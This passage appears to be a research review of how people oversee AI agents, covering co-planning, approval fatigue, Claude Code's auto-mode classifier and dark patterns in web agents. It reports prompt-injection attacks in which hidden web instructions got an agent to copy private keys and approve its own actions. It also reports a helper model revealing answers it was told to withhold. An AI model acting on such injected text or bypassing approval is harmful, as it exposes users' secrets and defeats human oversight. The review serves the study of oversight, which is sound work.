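The better-informed helper added about 35 correct answers, but the agent asked for help on only about 16 questions, so those requests can't account for the whole gain. The helper also improved the plans, and on 18% of the questions the agent produced no answer and the helper supplied one. The written solutions often contained the answer. The researchers told the helper not to reveal it, but the helper did so in 6% of the tasks the agent answered.

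Mozannar and colleagues consider the gain a lower bound, since a real user can step in at any time. But the gain could also be an overestimate, because a real user rarely has a worked solution available. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that studies of two similar systems, Cocoa and CowPilot, also found that agents did better with a person involved.

The gain from 30% to 52% is poor evidence of how much help a current agent needs with such questions, because the figures date from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since. By July 2025 the best autonomous systems scored about 80% on GAIA's separate test questions, where people score 92%. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly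 five hours. Some developers now describe leaving agents to run for days. Co-planning is still useful because people also contribute context and preferences, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* points out, and even a more capable model has to be told facts such as where the family lives.

### What the twelve users did

In the user study, 12 participants each had an hour to run three tasks at the same time. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Six thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting an item in a shopping basket, while five wanted it to ask more questions about vague requests. The participants rated the system's usability at about 75 out of 100, but only five wanted to use it often.

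Participants varied in how carefully they checked the agent's work. One read the code and every screenshot. Another noticed the unofficial ticket prices but decided to trust the answer anyway.

The approval steps did matter for security. Mozannar and colleagues set up 24 attacks, such as a fake browser update and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked with the safeguards on. With them off, hidden instructions got the agent to copy private keys, and to log in to its own control screen and approve its own actions.

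### How developers supervise coding agents

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise a coding agent on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw their process. Sheridan's cycle separates planning from teaching, but these developers wrote their plans in ordinary language and gave them straight to the agent. One said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Teaching became a separate stage later, when they found faults in finished work and told the agent to fix them. The drawings also included waiting, a stage missing from Sheridan's cycle, during which developers planned the next task, did other work or watched YouTube.

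In 102 online discussions from the summer of 2026, developers said they put much of their effort into the plan so they would have less to correct afterwards. They listed what the agent must not do and which files it could change, and wrote a one-line definition of "done". Some had the agent question them about gaps in the plan, or had a second model criticise it. Of the 1,114 passages about supervision that the researchers marked in the first 30 discussions, 366 were about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and only 73 about live monitoring.

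These counts show what developers discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers also chose the discussions with the most material about supervision. They did not test whether careful planning reduces later corrections.

Developers noticed that in long sessions the agent may give written guidance less weight as other text accumulates. Some therefore use *hooks*, small programs that run automatically at fixed points, for example to run a test after every edit. Shared instruction files could also bring back the problem of supervisors who disagree, but Park and colleagues' account concerns individual developers.

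Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found four kinds of oversight: control set in advance, co-planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. They conclude that oversight is preventive as well as reactive. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is consistent with this. Across about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A language model classified who had made each decision.

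### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user chose otherwise. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops.

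Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, but as they gain experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The agent also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance, since only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

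### Earned trust or inattention?

The strongest evidence of inattention comes from a product announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence because most requests are harmless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

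An automatic classifier that checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, or 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better with their own code. Anthropic also used the result to justify making the classifier the default. Even so, the gap between people and the classifier is very large. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and the decline within sessions fits that finding.

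An experienced user who stops approving each action may be giving up a check that caught very little. Trust in the agent can rest on better evidence, such as its results. Among Anthropic staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users still pay attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and rejecting one may only mean asking for changes.

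Inattention seems to better explain how people answer permission requests, and trust may partly explain why they stop answering them. The interruption figures can't show whether experienced users step in at the right moments. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also notes that little is known about whether developers who review code carefully look as closely at the actions they approve.

### When overseeing wears down the overseer

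Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. They argue that constant requests for approval cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. People who hand over a task also practise it less, so they become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator has to take over in the rare, difficult cases, for which automation has left them least prepared. Finally, developers may train later agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations over correct work.

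The third step connects guidance that an agent only follows with guidance that changes its parameters. For example, a click approving a single command could become training data for the next model.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired reader may not examine them.

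The evidence for lost skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Much of it comes from people's own accounts and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it doesn't show how much judgement a developer loses after a year of supervising agents. But a loss would matter, because in Anthropic's study of expertise, sessions by users the classifier rated as novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Some developers already try to prevent this loss, including one in Park and colleagues' discussions who periodically rewrites a risky piece of code by hand to keep a mental map of the system.

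### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

A user who watches an agent browse can also miss things they would have noticed alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 *dark patterns*, designs that push visitors into choices they might not want, such as a pre-ticked box. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

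| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of all 16 patterns | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Overseeing the agent improved the result for ten patterns and worsened it for two. For the other four, everyone avoided the trick either way. But the share of answers in which people reported noticing no manipulation rose from 59% to 66%. People often avoided a trick without recognising it, because the agent did something unexpected and they stopped the task.

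Tang and colleagues call one cause *attentional tunnelling*, in which participants looked at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. The screen also showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, so participants had to switch between them. Of the 22 participants, 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Operator itself probably accounts for much of the improvement. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the first five in the table. People overseeing it avoided those five 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people acting alone, so they still often failed on the decisions the agent would have referred to them. The exact rates are uncertain because only about 11 people saw each pattern in each condition, and skipping a recording is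 easier than abandoning a real purchase.

### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both the software and the workplace. Users could write down their own recommendation on an important decision before seeing the agent's. An agent could finish a unit of work before presenting it for review, much as g-AMIE finishes an interview before a physician reviews the case. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and treat a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs rest. Anthropic did something similar in its experiment. Such monitoring could become workplace surveillance.

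Mitchell and colleagues also propose separating the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from it. That is difficult when the supervisor is the user, who wants the task finished. They also note that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

Tang and colleagues would have the agent mark on the page what it has read and which options it considered, and ask the user whenever several choices are reasonable. They would leave decisions such as accepting legal terms to people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a permission prompt doesn't ensure that users understand what they are allowing, which supports making requests more informative.

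Anthropic's solution is to stop asking the user for most routine approvals. Its classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, though the company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for each approval. The user then has to judge individual commands in a session that has already run into trouble, perhaps without having followed it. Two Magentic-UI participants had the same difficulty when they returned to a task they had left running, and two others suggested a short summary of each task's status.
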